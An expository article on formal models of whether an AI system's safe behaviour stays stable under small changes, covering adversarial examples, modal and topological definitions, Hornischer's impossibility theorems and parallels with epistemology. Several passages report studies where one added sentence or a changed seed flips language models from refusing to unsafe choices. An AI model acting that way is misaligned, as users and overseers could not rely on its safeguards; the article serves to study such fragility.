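# Formal models of the stability of an AI system's safe behaviour under small changes

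## What does it mean for safe behaviour to be stable under small changes?

An AI system may behave safely in one situation and unsafely in a nearly identical one. For example, a system that normally asks a person before taking a risky step may not ask if someone rewords a request or retrains the system on slightly different data. Formal models of stability describe this kind of failure mathematically. To build one, a researcher specifies what can vary, defines when two situations count as similar, and works out whether a behaviour persists across all the similar situations. These models draw on modal logic (the logic of "necessarily" and "possibly"), topology (the mathematics of nearness), probability theory and the theory of decision processes. Machine-learning researchers mostly call this persistence "robustness", while logicians and philosophers also call it "stability".

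### Where the question comes from

Much of the current interest goes back to image recognition. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues studied neural networks, programs that learn a task from examples by adjusting many numerical weights. They took a picture x that a network classified correctly, picked a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change r to the pixels that would make the network give x + r that label. An exact search is hard, so they approximated it. For every network they studied and every picture they tried, they found a change that worked and that a person could barely see. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples.

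Random noise did far less damage. On handwritten digits, a network misclassified every adversarial image but still classified about half the images correctly under random noise roughly sixteen times as strong, which left them almost unreadable. So a tester who samples at random around a correctly handled input can miss a failure very close to it. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attributed this vulnerability to the largely linear way in which networks process their inputs. Researchers are still studying it, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) reports that it affects most convolutional networks.

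A system can fail in this way without being attacked. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, collect cases in which models did well in tests and badly in use. During development, one model graded a diabetic eye disease as well as certified ophthalmologists, but it could not grade many of the images that clinics in Thailand took in poor light. Language models have a similar problem. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) reviews evidence that meaningless differences between prompts lead to very different answers, and argues that a model's answers to safety questions are a poor guide to what an agent built on it will do. Rodríguez Salgado (2026), in *History Anchors*, found that adding one sentence to otherwise identical scenarios raised the rate of unsafe choices in several leading models from 0% to between 91% and 98%.

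Epistemologists have long asked a similar question about knowledge. Bertrand Russell imagined someone who reads the correct time from a clock without knowing that it stopped exactly twenty-four hours earlier. Their belief is true, but most people would deny that they know the time, because looking a minute earlier would have misled them. Many epistemologists therefore hold that knowledge requires a belief that could not easily have been wrong. They call this the safety condition, though "safety" here has nothing to do with harm. Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, draws a parallel with a network that correctly recognises a stop sign but would misclassify it after a small change to the image. The parallel is only an analogy, since a network's output need not be a belief. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, goes further and holds that trust in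 an algorithm depends on whether its users are in a position to know that its outputs are correct. A high proportion of correct outputs is not enough, because the algorithm may be relying on the wrong features.

### States and behaviours

A state, s, is everything that a model allows to vary. A behaviour, φ (phi), is represented by the set of states in which the system shows it. For example, "classifies the image as a 2" is the set of all images that the system labels 2. Logical words then correspond to operations on sets. "Not φ", written ¬φ, is the set of all other states, and "φ and ψ" is the set of states in both φ and ψ.

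The notation M, s ⊨ φ means that the system M shows behaviour φ in state s. Hornischer stresses that this is an outside observer's statement about the system. It does not attribute to the system a belief that φ or any internal representation of φ. Likewise, M, s ⊨ ¬φ means only that the system fails to show φ, which is a weaker claim than that the system has judged φ to be false.

A hypothetical agent receives a risk score x between 0 and 1 before each action. It pauses for human approval when x is above 0.6 and otherwise acts on its own. The state is the score. The behaviour "pauses" is the set of scores above 0.6, and "acts" is the set of scores from 0 to 0.6 inclusive. At x = 0.62 the agent pauses, but if the score falls by 0.03, to 0.59, it acts. A threshold is enough to make the agent's behaviour sensitive to a small change, even without a neural network or an attacker.

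### What may change

It makes little sense to call a system stable without saying which changes it is stable against. In Freiesleben and Grote's account, stability relates a target (the thing that should stay put) to a modifier (the thing that changes), within a domain (the changes under consideration) and up to a tolerance (how far the target may move). The target is stable if no setting of the modifier within the domain moves it by more than the tolerance. For the pausing agent, the target is its choice, the modifier is the score, and the domain might be all shifts of less than 0.05. The tolerance is zero because the agent either pauses or doesn't.

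The input is the most familiar modifier. Similar inputs could be images with nearly the same pixels, prompts that mean the same thing, or loan applications that differ only in the applicant's gender. Hornischer also considers states that contain more than an input, such as pairs (w, x) of weights and input, or states that include the training data or the conditions of deployment. Suppose further training moves the pausing agent's threshold from 0.6 to 0.63. The agent now acts at x = 0.62, although the score has not changed.

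The environment or the objective can also change, for instance if approval starts to take an hour instead of a minute, or if the agent's reward for finishing quickly goes up. A change in the evidence usually affects a judgment about safety rather than the behaviour itself. For example, new information might overturn an inspector's verdict based on a hundred clean test runs. Finally, an agent may alter its own design or build a successor, and its old rule about pausing may not carry over.

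Whether safe behaviour can be defined as a set of states depends on what the state includes. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small language model, on 876 harmful prompts under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature (the setting that controls how random the choice of words is). For 32% of the prompts, the model's response changed at least once between refusing, partly complying and complying, even though the prompt stayed the same. The figure was 27.3% when a different model judged the answers. If the state is the prompt alone, "refuses" is not a well-defined set of states for these prompts, because the same state sometimes belongs to it and sometimes does not. The researcher has to include the seed and temperature in the state or work with probabilities.

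### Similar states and the operator □

The simplest way to define which states are similar is to pick a distance d and a margin ε (epsilon) greater than zero, and count two states as similar when the distance between them is less than ε. For risk scores, the distance is the absolute difference between the two numbers. For images, a common choice is the square root of the sum of squared differences between corresponding pixels.

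The stability operator □, usually read "box", then has a short definition:

M, s ⊨ □φ if and only if M, s′ ⊨ φ for every state s′ similar to s.

□φ holds in a state when the system shows φ in that state and in every similar one. This reading of □ comes from the logician Saul Kripke's semantics, in which "necessarily φ" means that φ is true in every possible world that a fixed relation links to this one. Here the worlds are states and the relation is similarity. Since every state is similar to itself, □φ implies φ.

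With ε = 0.05, the scores similar to x = 0.70 lie between 0.65 and 0.75. The pausing agent pauses at all of them, so □(pauses) is true. At x = 0.62 the agent pauses, but not stably, because it acts at the similar score 0.59. It pauses stably at scores of 0.65 and above, and acts stably at scores of 0.55 and below. Between those scores it does neither, so an agent that doesn't pause stably doesn't necessarily act stably.

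The definition's usefulness depends on how it measures distance. Adding one sentence to a long prompt is a small change if distance is measured in characters, but possibly a large one if it is measured by difference in meaning. Rodríguez Salgado's result is therefore a failure of stability on the first measure, but not obviously on the second. Researchers have not agreed on the right distance even for images, where pixels offer a natural starting point.

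Local stability means that □φ holds in a particular state. Global stability requires φ → □φ to hold in every allowed state, so that wherever the system shows φ, it shows φ stably. This requirement is met in any state where φ is false, so an agent that never paused would satisfy it for "pauses". The agent with the 0.6 threshold is locally stable at 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90, and a tester who tried only those scores would find nothing wrong. It is not globally stable, because at every score between 0.6 and 0.65 it pauses but does not pause stably. A smaller ε narrows that band without eliminating it. Someone who relies on the agent cannot choose which scores will turn up, so they would want global stability.

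### Stability and correctness

The definition of □φ does not depend on whether φ is desirable. At x = 0.3, the pausing agent stably acts. If the software that computes the score has badly underestimated the danger of deleting a database, the agent's unsafe behaviour is stable, so small disturbances will not change it.

Russell's stopped clock illustrates the same point. Its reading is stable because it shows three o'clock whatever the actual time is, but a small change in the actual time can make a correct reading wrong. "Shows three o'clock" and "shows the right time" are different behaviours, that is, different sets of states, and only the second is fragile. A researcher who cares about correctness therefore has to write it into φ. For the pausing agent, this means enlarging the state to a pair (x, r), where r is the real risk, and studying the behaviour "pauses if r is high" instead of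 "pauses".

Freiesleben and Grote mention that saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a network's decision, are largely insensitive to the details of the network. This stability is a flaw, because an explanation of a network ought to change when the network does. Correct behaviour can also be unstable. In *Robust Classification in ML*, Pichler and Tagliaferri (2026) give the example of a sloppily written 5 that a classifier labels correctly, although a slight change to the image might turn the label into a 3.

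Some small changes should alter a system's behaviour. Szegedy and colleagues could treat every change of label as an error because a barely visible alteration does not turn a picture of one object into a picture of another. The same assumption does not hold for risk scores. If a score drops from 0.62 to 0.59 and the agent switches from pausing to acting, the switch is a fault if the drop is measurement noise, but it is what the designer intended if the risk has really fallen below the level at which approval is worth the delay. The score alone does not show which has happened.

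### Open sets, boundaries and connected spaces

Several of the formal models replace the fixed margin with ideas from topology. A set of states is open if every state in it can change by some amount, however small, in any possible direction without leaving the set. The scores above 0.6 form an open set. A score of 0.62 can change by anything less than 0.02 and stay in the set, and a score of 0.6001 can change by anything less than 0.0001. (At x = 1 only downward changes are possible, and small ones stay in the set.) The scores up to and including 0.6 do not form an open set, because any increase from 0.6 leaves the set. A topology need not come from a distance. It is a list of the sets that count as open, and it must contain the empty set, the whole space, the overlap of any two sets on the list, and the union of any number of them.

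The interior of a set is the largest open set inside it, like a country on a map without its border line. The interior of "acts" is the set of scores strictly below 0.6. At these scores, acting is stable in the topological sense, with some margin that may differ from state to state. The decision boundary is the set of states that have both φ-states and ¬φ-states arbitrarily close by. For the agent, it is the single score 0.6. The score 0.62 is near the boundary but not on it, so pausing there is stable in the topological sense but not with a margin of 0.05.

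A space is connected (strictly, path-connected) if one can get from any allowed state to any other by continuous change without passing through a state that is not allowed. The scores from 0 to 1 form a connected space, so anyone who slides from 0.9 down to 0.1 has to cross 0.6 on the way. In any connected space, a behaviour that the system shows in some states but not in others has a decision boundary somewhere. If the scoring software only ever produced scores below 0.3 or above 0.9, the allowed scores would form two separate pieces. With a margin of 0.05, the agent would then never switch between pausing and acting from one score to a similar one, and in that sense its pausing would be trivial. Whether real inputs form a connected space depends on the kind of input. Hornischer finds it plausible that realistic images do, since it seems possible to morph any such picture into any other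 through a series of pictures that all look real.

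## Can the same safety margin hold for every input?

The designer of the pausing agent might want to guarantee that whenever the agent pauses, it would also have paused at any score less than 0.05 away. This is global stability with a fixed margin, meaning that ε is the same in every state. Hornischer proved that on a connected space, no system can provide this guarantee for a behaviour that it shows in some states but not in others.

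### The chain argument

Hornischer's Theorem 1 applies to a set of allowed states that is path-connected under a distance d, and to a positive margin ε. If φ → □φ holds in every allowed state, then the system shows φ either in all of them or in none.

Suppose that pausing were globally stable with ε = 0.05. The agent pauses at a score of 0.80, and by assumption it pauses there stably, so it also pauses at 0.76, which is 0.04 away. By the same reasoning it pauses at 0.72 and, ten steps from 0.80, at 0.40. But the agent acts at 0.40, so pausing cannot be globally stable. In the real agent, the chain breaks at the fifth step. The agent pauses at 0.64, but not stably, because it acts at 0.60.

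For the general case, suppose a continuous path through allowed states connects a state s with the behaviour φ to a state s′ without it. The path is a continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1, so it is uniformly continuous and can be cut into finitely many steps, each shorter than ε. Since φ holds at s, global stability implies that it holds at the end of each step, including at s′, which contradicts the choice of s′.

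A smaller margin only makes the chain longer. With ε = 0.001, five hundred steps of 0.0008 lead from 0.80 to 0.40. Moving the threshold doesn't help either, and the argument holds whatever the system's training, size or accuracy. But the theorem doesn't determine how many states are unstable. For the pausing agent with ε = 0.05, they make up only a twentieth of the range.

Hornischer notes that the theorem holds for any similarity relation under which a chain of similar states links every state to every other, even if no distance is defined. It therefore still applies when scores are rounded. If the scoring software reports only two decimals, no continuous path joins the scores, but neighbouring scores are only 0.01 apart, so a chain of similar scores still links 0.80 to 0.40.

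### Clusters of linked states

A weaker conclusion holds without connectedness. Two states belong to the same cluster if a chain of allowed states links them in steps shorter than ε. Within each cluster, the system shows a globally stable behaviour in every state or in none. Theorem 1 is a special case, because a path-connected space is a single cluster for every ε.

Designers sometimes want a system to be constant on each cluster. Hornischer's example is a classifier with two classes that lie well apart in the input space, so that each forms its own cluster. The same would apply to the pausing agent if its scores were always below 0.3 or above 0.9. Constancy is also harmless in automated loan decisions if two applications count as similar when they differ at most in the applicant's gender. Each cluster then contains only applications that match in everything else, and a lender who wants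 to treat applicants equally wants the same decision for every application in a cluster.

Whether a language model can be stable on every prompt depends on what counts as a similar prompt. If similar prompts must have exactly the same meaning, then every prompt in a chain of similar prompts has the same meaning, and a model could stably refuse one request and stably answer another. If they only need to have nearly the same meaning, small shifts can add up, and a long enough chain might lead from a harmful request to a harmless one. A model that refused the harmful request could then be globally stable only by refusing the harmless one too.

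No amount of training can make the right behaviour globally stable when inputs that require different answers lie close together or are linked by a chain of close inputs, because the right behaviour then varies within a single cluster. Hornischer argues that many real classification tasks are like this, with data points that have both positive and negative examples within ε.

### The same argument about knowledge

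Hornischer points out that the proof resembles an argument that the philosopher Timothy Williamson made in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000). Williamson calls a condition luminous if anyone who is in it is in a position to know that they are. Feeling cold seems like a good candidate. Srinivasan (2013), in *Are We Luminous?*, lays out his case against it with a woman who wakes up freezing at dawn, warms up very slowly and feels hot by noon. She attends closely to how cold she feels all morning, so if she is in a position to know that she feels cold, she does know it. She cannot detect the change over a single millisecond. The argument rests on four claims, each with a counterpart for the pausing agent:

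| The cold morning | The pausing agent |
|---|---|
| Whenever she feels cold, she knows that she does. | Whenever the agent pauses, it pauses stably. |
| If she knows at one moment that she feels cold, she still feels cold a millisecond later. | If the agent pauses stably at a score, it also pauses at the score 0.04 lower. |
| She feels cold at dawn. | The agent pauses at 0.80. |
| She does not feel cold at noon. | The agent does not pause at 0.40. |

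The four claims in each column cannot all be true. Williamson rejects luminosity, the claim in the first row. He exempts trivial conditions, such as those that always or never hold, just as Theorem 1 exempts behaviours that the system shows everywhere or nowhere.

Most of Williamson's critics attack the second row instead. The woman might stop believing that she feels cold at the very moment she stops feeling cold. Her belief would then never be false, and it is unclear why she couldn't know that she feels cold in the last moment that she does. Srinivasan replies that knowledge also requires her to avoid error in very similar situations that never actually happen. Given how human beliefs work, in some of those situations she would still believe that she felt cold slightly after she had stopped. De Rizzo (2025) argues in *Luminous, Ergo Bright Beliefs* that Williamson's argument is inconclusive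 when the condition in question is itself a belief.

None of this helps the designer of the pausing agent. The second row of the right-hand column is true by the definition of □, because 0.04 is less than the margin. The designer can reject the definition, deny that a chain connects the scores, or accept that the agent sometimes pauses without pausing stably.

### Stability of stability

Relying on the agent only where it pauses stably still leaves a boundary, because stable pausing is also a behaviour, and the set of states where it occurs has its own boundary.

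Stable pausing is itself stable, written □□(pauses), when every score less than 0.05 away is at least 0.65, the lowest score at which pausing is stable. This requires a score of at least 0.70. Each further □ raises the minimum by 0.05. With eight □s only a score of 1 qualifies, and with nine no score does, even though the agent pauses on two fifths of the range. Axiom 4 of modal logic, the principle that □φ implies □□φ, therefore fails for a fixed margin.

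The extra margin matters to anyone who cannot observe the state exactly. Suppose an inspector reads the score from an instrument that is off by less than 0.05 and wants to confirm that the agent is pausing stably. A reading of 0.66 isn't enough, because the true score might be 0.62. The inspector needs a reading of at least 0.70, the lowest score at which □□(pauses) holds.

De Rizzo restates Williamson's parallel argument about knowing that one knows. Mr. Magoo looks at a distant tree that is 666 inches tall. His eyesight is too poor to rule out a height one inch below the real one, and he knows this about himself. He knows that the tree isn't 1 inch tall. Suppose that whenever he knows something, he knows that he knows it, and that he knows everything that follows logically from what he knows. If the tree were 2 inches tall, he wouldn't know that it isn't 1 inch tall. But he knows that he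 knows it isn't 1 inch tall, so he can conclude that it isn't 2 inches tall. By repeating this reasoning, he comes to "know" that the tree isn't 666 inches tall, although it is.

For knowledge, one can reject either the assumption that knowing something implies knowing that one knows it, or the assumption that one knows the logical consequences of what one knows. With a fixed margin ε, stability does carry over to logical consequences, because if φ and φ → ψ both hold at every state closer than ε, so does ψ. The step from □φ to □□φ must therefore be rejected.

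### Certifying some inputs and separating others

One response to Theorem 1 is to give up global stability and prove □φ only for selected inputs, as much of the work on verifying neural networks does. A proof for the score 0.70 doesn't guarantee that the agent pauses stably at any other score, even a similar one. The designer could instead run the check on every input as it arrives, but would then have to decide what the agent should do when the check fails.

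Another option is to keep the inputs apart. *Buridan's Principle* (Lamport, 2012) explains that digital computers depend on this. A circuit reads a bit as 0 if its voltage lies in one range and as 1 if it lies in another. Designers control when the circuit reads a register, so they can ensure that it never does so while a bit is changing and its voltage is between the two ranges. They lose that control when the computer receives signals from an outside device with its own timing, and a similar problem arises with video input.

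The pausing agent's designer would face the same difficulty. Even if the scores fell into two separate clusters, the situations the software assesses might still form a connected space. If so, somewhere in that space a slight change in the situation makes the score jump from one cluster to the other, and Theorem 1 applies to the software and the agent together.

### Adding an "abstain" answer

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) observe in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* that a fixed margin cannot hold at every point unless the model is degenerate. They therefore add an extra answer, ⊥, which means that the network declines to classify the input. They call a network globally robust if no two inputs within ε of each other receive different classes, though one may receive a class and the other ⊥.

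To build such a network, they use a bound on how fast its outputs can change. A classifier computes a number yᵢ for each class i and picks the class j with the highest. Let Kᵢ be an upper bound on how much yᵢ can change per unit of change in the input, known as a Lipschitz bound. If the input moves by at most ε, the winning number can fall by at most Kⱼε, and a rival can rise by at most Kᵢε. So they give the abstain answer the number

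y⊥ = the largest value of yᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)ε over all rivals i.

If yⱼ is still higher than y⊥, no other class can score higher than j within a distance of ε, and the network answers j. Otherwise it abstains. Running this test with half the margin is enough to keep different answers more than ε apart, because each side of the boundary contributes half the gap.

In a simple version of the pausing agent, the number for "pause" is x and the number for "act" is 1.2 − x, so they tie at x = 0.6 and both bounds equal 1. With half of 0.05 as the margin, the number for "abstain" is the lower of the other two numbers plus 0.05. At x = 0.62, "pause" has 0.62, "act" has 0.58 and "abstain" has 0.63, so the agent abstains. At x = 0.63, "pause" has 0.63 and "abstain" has 0.62, so it pauses. The agent acts below 0.575, abstains between 0.575 and 0.625, and pauses above 0.625, so no shift in x of 0.05 or less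 can turn a pause directly into an action.

A network that always abstained would also satisfy the definition, so Leino and colleagues count correct answers too. During training they treat ⊥ as always wrong, which pushes the band of abstentions away from the training examples. On a standard set of handwritten digits, with ε = 1.58, their network classified 63% of the test images correctly with a certified margin, more than any earlier method. The spacing of the data limits this approach. Leino and colleagues prove that if two inputs receive different labels and both have a margin of ε, they must lie more than 2ε apart, because otherwise the point halfway between them would need both labels.

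The certificates are also only as reliable as the Lipschitz bounds. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) observes that the method Leino and colleagues use to compute the bounds isn't guaranteed to be sound, so a computed bound could be too low and a certificate wrong. It presents a program, written in a language with machine-checked proofs, that computes sound bounds after training.

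Even with perfect bounds, abstention doesn't get around Theorem 1. Any behaviour that varies on a connected space has a boundary, and abstention replaces the one at 0.6 with two, at 0.575 and 0.625. The agent now pauses only at scores above 0.625, so it pauses at 0.63 but abstains at 0.62. Abstention isn't stable either, because the band is only 0.05 wide and every score in it is less than 0.05 from a score at which the agent acts or pauses.

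This can still be worthwhile. An eye-disease classifier that switches between a diagnosis and a referral to a doctor does less harm than one that switches between two diagnoses. But the pausing agent either takes a risky step or doesn't, so an abstention has to lead to one or the other. If abstaining means handing the decision to a person, it is the same as pausing, and the boundary between acting and not acting has only moved from 0.6 to 0.575.

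### Buridan's Principle

Lamport, a computer scientist, reached a related conclusion in 1984 about physical devices. His example is Buridan's ass, which stands between two bales of hay and starves because it has no reason to prefer either. Put the bales at positions 0 and 1, and let Aₜ(x) be the ass's position at time t if it starts at x. An ass that starts at a bale stays there, so Aₜ(0) = 0 and Aₜ(1) = 1. If the final position depends continuously on the starting position, some starting positions must leave the ass between the bales at time t, however large t is. Lamport generalises this to the principle that no device can make a discrete decision, based on a continuous range of inputs, within a bounded length of time.

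Adding a special action for cases of indecision, as people often suggest, doesn't solve the problem. A driver at a railway crossing could stop whenever he can't tell whether he has time to cross, but Lamport replies that this "merely pushes the decision back one level", because the driver still has to decide whether he can tell. A classifier that can abstain has the same problem, because it still has to decide whether to abstain. Random disturbances don't help either. They make it impossible to starve the ass on purpose, but they are as likely to push the ass into the undecided range as out of it.

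Theorem 1 and Buridan's Principle describe different failures. Theorem 1 assumes that the system answers in every state, and shows that the answer must flip somewhere between two similar states. Buridan's Principle assumes that the mechanism is continuous and so cannot jump, and shows that it will sometimes have no answer when time runs out. Both results depend on the inputs being connected.

In practice, the indecision Lamport describes is easier to manage. In a well-designed circuit, the chance of still being undecided falls exponentially with the time allowed, so a short wait makes it negligible. Lamport stresses that no experiment could show that a decision takes unbounded time, and he reads the principle as a warning that decisions may occasionally take far longer than expected. If waiting is safe, a system can sometimes avoid the harm. A driver heading for a tree in the middle of the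 road can slow down more the closer he would come to hitting it. He may then sit in front of the tree for a while before he picks a side, but he won't crash. An agent that takes no risky step until it has reached a decision is protected from indecision in the same way, but not from a score that drifts from 0.62 to 0.59.

Lamport mentions two psychological models in which the time needed for a choice grows without limit as the stimulus approaches the point where the correct answer changes. A margin can similarly shrink as the score approaches the threshold. The pausing agent has some margin at every score where it pauses, and Theorem 1 rules out only a single margin that works for all of those scores.

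## Which requirements on stable behaviour contradict one another?

Theorem 1 concerns one definition of stability, with the same margin in every state, so it leaves open whether a better definition would avoid the problem. Hornischer therefore proved a second theorem that replaces the definition with a few rules of reasoning and four principles about stability and trust. Each principle looks reasonable on its own, but together with the rules they imply that every trustworthy behaviour is trivial, meaning that it never changes between similar states.

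### Reasoning about □ without defining it

Before Kripke, logicians had no formal account of what makes "necessarily φ" true. They wrote down laws that "necessarily" ought to obey and studied what followed from them. Hornischer treats □ in the same way. A sentence is a law of the system if it holds in every state, and he makes only weak assumptions about these laws:

- They are consistent and obey classical logic.
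- If the system stably shows "φ and ψ", it stably shows φ and stably shows ψ.
- If two descriptions are provably equivalent, one can replace the other after □.

He also uses "somewhere φ" to mean that at least one state shows φ, with the ordinary rules for such statements. He does not assume that two individually stable behaviours are also stable in combination, because this is false under some probabilistic definitions of stability.

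Trustworthiness is also undefined. Roughly, a behaviour is trustworthy if people can rely on it when the system shows it, but it is hard to say what that takes. Hornischer lets T stand for the set of trustworthy behaviours and assumes nothing about T beyond the principles. For the pausing agent, "acts" is a natural candidate, because anyone who leaves the agent unattended relies on it to act without approval only when the step is harmless enough.

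### The four principles

| Principle | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Factivity | □φ → φ | If the system stably shows a behaviour, it shows it. |
| Robustness | φ → □φ, for every φ in T | Whenever the system shows a trustworthy behaviour, it does so stably. |
| Countermodels | ¬φ → somewhere □¬φ, for every φ in T | If the system ever fails to show a trustworthy behaviour, there is a state in which it stably fails to show it. |
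| Moore-closure | If φ is in T, so is φ ∨ □¬φ, or something equivalent to it | If a behaviour is trustworthy, so is "shows it, or stably doesn't". |

Factivity holds under any definition by which a state is similar to itself. In support of Robustness, Hornischer cites the European Commission's expert group on AI, which requires trustworthy AI to be lawful, ethical and robust.

Countermodels is a modest falsifiability requirement. It allows a classifier to withhold the label "7" from an image on the border between a 1 and a 7, even if a slight change to that image would produce the label. But there must be some other image that the classifier stably does not call a 7, such as a clearly written 2 or an entirely black picture. If a slight change could make the classifier call even the black picture a 7, the label would deserve little trust. The pausing agent meets this requirement for "acts"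 because it stably pauses at 0.80.

The formula in Moore-closure, φ ∨ □¬φ, is the dual Moore sentence of φ. It is false only when the system does not show φ but a small change could make it do so. For the pausing agent with a margin of 0.05, "acts, or stably pauses" is false only at scores between 0.60 and 0.65, where the agent pauses but a small drop could make it act. The dual Moore sentence therefore means that a small change cannot trick the system into φ. Hornischer argues that this matters for trust, because if a small change can trick a classifier into calling an image a 2, the classifier was not very certain when it withheld that label.

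The name comes from Moore's paradox, which concerns sentences such as "P, but I don't know it". Such a sentence can be true, but the speaker cannot know it, because they would have to know both P and that they don't know P. The negation of the dual Moore sentence, "the system does not show φ, but this absence of φ is not stable", has the same form, with stability in place of knowledge.

### Theorem 2 and its proof

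By Theorem 2, if the four principles hold, then ◇φ ↔ □φ is a law for every trustworthy behaviour φ, where ◇φ is short for ¬□¬φ. If □φ means that all similar states show φ, then ◇φ means that at least one does. A trustworthy behaviour that occurs in one similar state therefore occurs in all of them, so it has no decision boundary.

The proof takes a trustworthy behaviour φ and writes ψ for its dual Moore sentence, φ ∨ □¬φ.

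1. Suppose that in some state s the system does not show φ but could be tricked into it. Then ψ is false in s.
2. By Moore-closure, ψ is trustworthy as well.
3. By Countermodels, there must be a state s′ in which the system stably fails to show ψ, so □¬ψ holds there.
4. ¬ψ is equivalent to "¬φ and ¬□¬φ". Since a stable combination has stable parts, both □¬φ and □¬□¬φ hold in s′.
5. By Factivity, □¬□¬φ implies ¬□¬φ, which contradicts □¬φ. So no state like s exists, and whenever the system does not show φ, it stably does not show it.
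6. By Robustness, whenever the system shows φ, it shows it stably. Every state therefore has either □φ or □¬φ, which makes φ trivial.

The pausing agent illustrates the problem with step 3. "Acts, or stably pauses" is stably false at a score only if every score within 0.05 of it lies between 0.60 and 0.65, which is impossible because that band is only 0.05 wide. At 0.62, for example, the similar scores include 0.59, where the agent acts and the sentence is true. Moving the threshold or shrinking the margin does not change this, because the band is always as wide as the margin.

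### Fitch's lemma

Hornischer adapted this proof from the paradox of knowability, which concerns the view that every truth can be known. *Fitch's Paradox of Knowability* (2002), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reports that the logician Frederic Fitch published the argument in 1963. He had learned it in 1945 from an anonymous referee, who was identified sixty years later as Alonzo Church.

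Suppose that every truth can be known, but that nobody ever knows a certain truth p. Then "p, and nobody ever knows p" is also true, so it can be known. Anyone who knew it would know p. But since knowledge implies truth, it would also be true that nobody ever knows p, which is a contradiction. So the fairly modest view that every truth can be known implies the absurd view that every truth is known. This result is called Fitch's lemma.

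The argument about knowledge becomes one about stability if we read "known" as "stable" and "it is possible that" as "in some state". The truths are then facts of the form "the system does not show φ", where φ is trustworthy. "Every truth can be known" becomes Countermodels, and "every truth is known" becomes the conclusion of step 5. Fitch did not need Moore-closure because his assumption covered all truths, including the awkward one about p. Hornischer's Countermodels principle covers only trustworthy behaviours, so he needs Moore-closure to apply it to the dual Moore sentence.

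The proof needs only part of Factivity. Step 5 applies it just to ◇φ, assuming that if the system is stably open to being tricked into φ, then it is open to being tricked into φ. Deriving ◇φ ↔ □φ from there also requires □φ → ◇φ. Hornischer calls these two assumptions Weak-factivity. They matter for definitions on which □φ means that φ is highly probable in states like the present one, because something highly probable can still be false. The paradox of knowability is similarly hard to avoid by weakening "known". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several philosophers who derived related paradoxes for "rationally believed", which does not imply truth.

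### Why a fixed margin satisfies all four

If the margin ε is fixed and T contains exactly the globally stable behaviours, Factivity holds as before, and Robustness holds because of how T is chosen.

To show that Countermodels holds, suppose the system does not show a globally stable behaviour φ in state s. Then it does not show φ in any similar state s′ either. If it did, it would show φ stably in s′, and therefore also in s, which is within ε of s′. So the system stably fails to show φ in s, and s is the required countermodel. The same argument shows that "φ, or stably not φ" is true in every state. Anything true in every state is globally stable, so Moore-closure also holds. By Theorem 2, all the behaviours in T are trivial, and when chains of similar states link all the states, this gives Theorem 1.

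Hornischer takes this as some support for the principles, because the most straightforward definition of stability satisfies them. The support is weak, because with a fixed margin only trivial behaviours are in T, and trivial behaviours satisfy Countermodels and Moore-closure on almost any definition. Using a fixed margin therefore never tests the principles on a behaviour that has a decision boundary.

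### Which principle is the weakest?

The theorem is recent, and nobody seems to have published a reply to it. Factivity is hard to fault, but the other three principles are open to objections.

Robustness rests partly on an analogy between trustworthy behaviour and knowledge, which Vandenburgh also draws on. But the safety condition on knowledge only excludes false beliefs formed by the same method in similar situations, and does not require someone to hold the same belief in all of them. Suppose that acting is harmless up to a score of 0.60. An agent that acts at 0.60 and pauses at 0.61 violates Robustness, but it has not made the kind of mistake that the safety condition excludes. The analogy therefore supports stable correctness more than stable acting. A designer would want "chooses correctly" to be a trivial behaviour, as it would be if the agent chose correctly in every state.

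However, giving up Robustness alone does not help much. Steps 1 to 5 do not use it, and they already imply that whenever the system fails to show a trustworthy behaviour φ, it also fails to show it in every similar state. If similarity is symmetric, as it is when defined by a distance, a state with φ can never be similar to a state without it, so φ is still trivial.

Countermodels is plausible for a behaviour like "labels the image as a 7", but the proof applies it to the dual Moore sentence. A stable counterexample to that sentence would be a state in which a small change can trick the system into φ, and this would have to remain true after every small change, including the one that makes the system show φ. No such state can exist, and the example of the black picture gives no reason to expect one. Hornischer notes that Countermodels is easier to satisfy if states include the model as well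 as the input, since the countermodel may then come from a different model. Even then, no model could provide a stable counterexample to the dual Moore sentence.

Work on the original paradox also points towards Countermodels as the principle to give up. In *Discovering knowability*, Artemov and Protopopescu derive the collapse of "can be known" into "is known" without using the Moore sentence, and they locate the fault in the principle that all truths can be known, which is the counterpart of Countermodels. But their result concerns all truths, so it does not settle what to give up when the principle covers only a chosen set T.

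Moore-closure is more demanding than it looks because, together with Robustness, it requires that if a small change cannot trick the agent into acting at one score, the same is true at every similar score. The agent fails this requirement at 0.65, where it stably pauses, because at the similar score of 0.64 a small drop could make it act. This is close to requiring that stability be stable (axiom 4, □φ → □□φ), which fails for a fixed margin. Moore-closure is a natural assumption on definitions that satisfy axiom 4, since it then follows for all globally stable behaviours, but it needs a separate argument on other definitions.

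Moore-closure also ignores whether being tricked would do any harm. Suppose that the risk score can drift upwards by less than 0.05 at a time but can never fall. Pausing is then globally stable without being trivial, since no series of drifts leads from pausing back to acting. At 0.54 the agent stably acts, because no single drift takes the score past 0.60. But the score could drift to 0.58, and from there another drift could make the agent pause. "Pauses, or stably acts" is therefore true at 0.54 but not stably true, so if trust requires stability, Moore-closure fails. This failure would not matter to a designer who only wants the agent to keep pausing once it has paused.

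### Escapes from the paradox

In *What One May Come to Know*, van Benthem sorts most proposed solutions to Fitch's paradox into those that weaken the logic and those that weaken the principle that all truths can be known. Hornischer suggests checking whether these solutions also work for stability, but leaves most of this open.

Neil Tennant restricts the principle to statements that can be known without contradiction. The matching restriction would require a stable countermodel to φ only when "stably not φ" is not self-contradictory. This exempts the dual Moore sentence and blocks step 3. Critics have complained that Tennant's only motive for the restriction is to avoid the paradox. That complaint has less force here, because it is reasonable not to require a countermodel that no system could have. Timothy Williamson constructed a statement that seems to pass Tennant's test but still leads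 to a contradiction, and the two have disagreed since about whether it passes.

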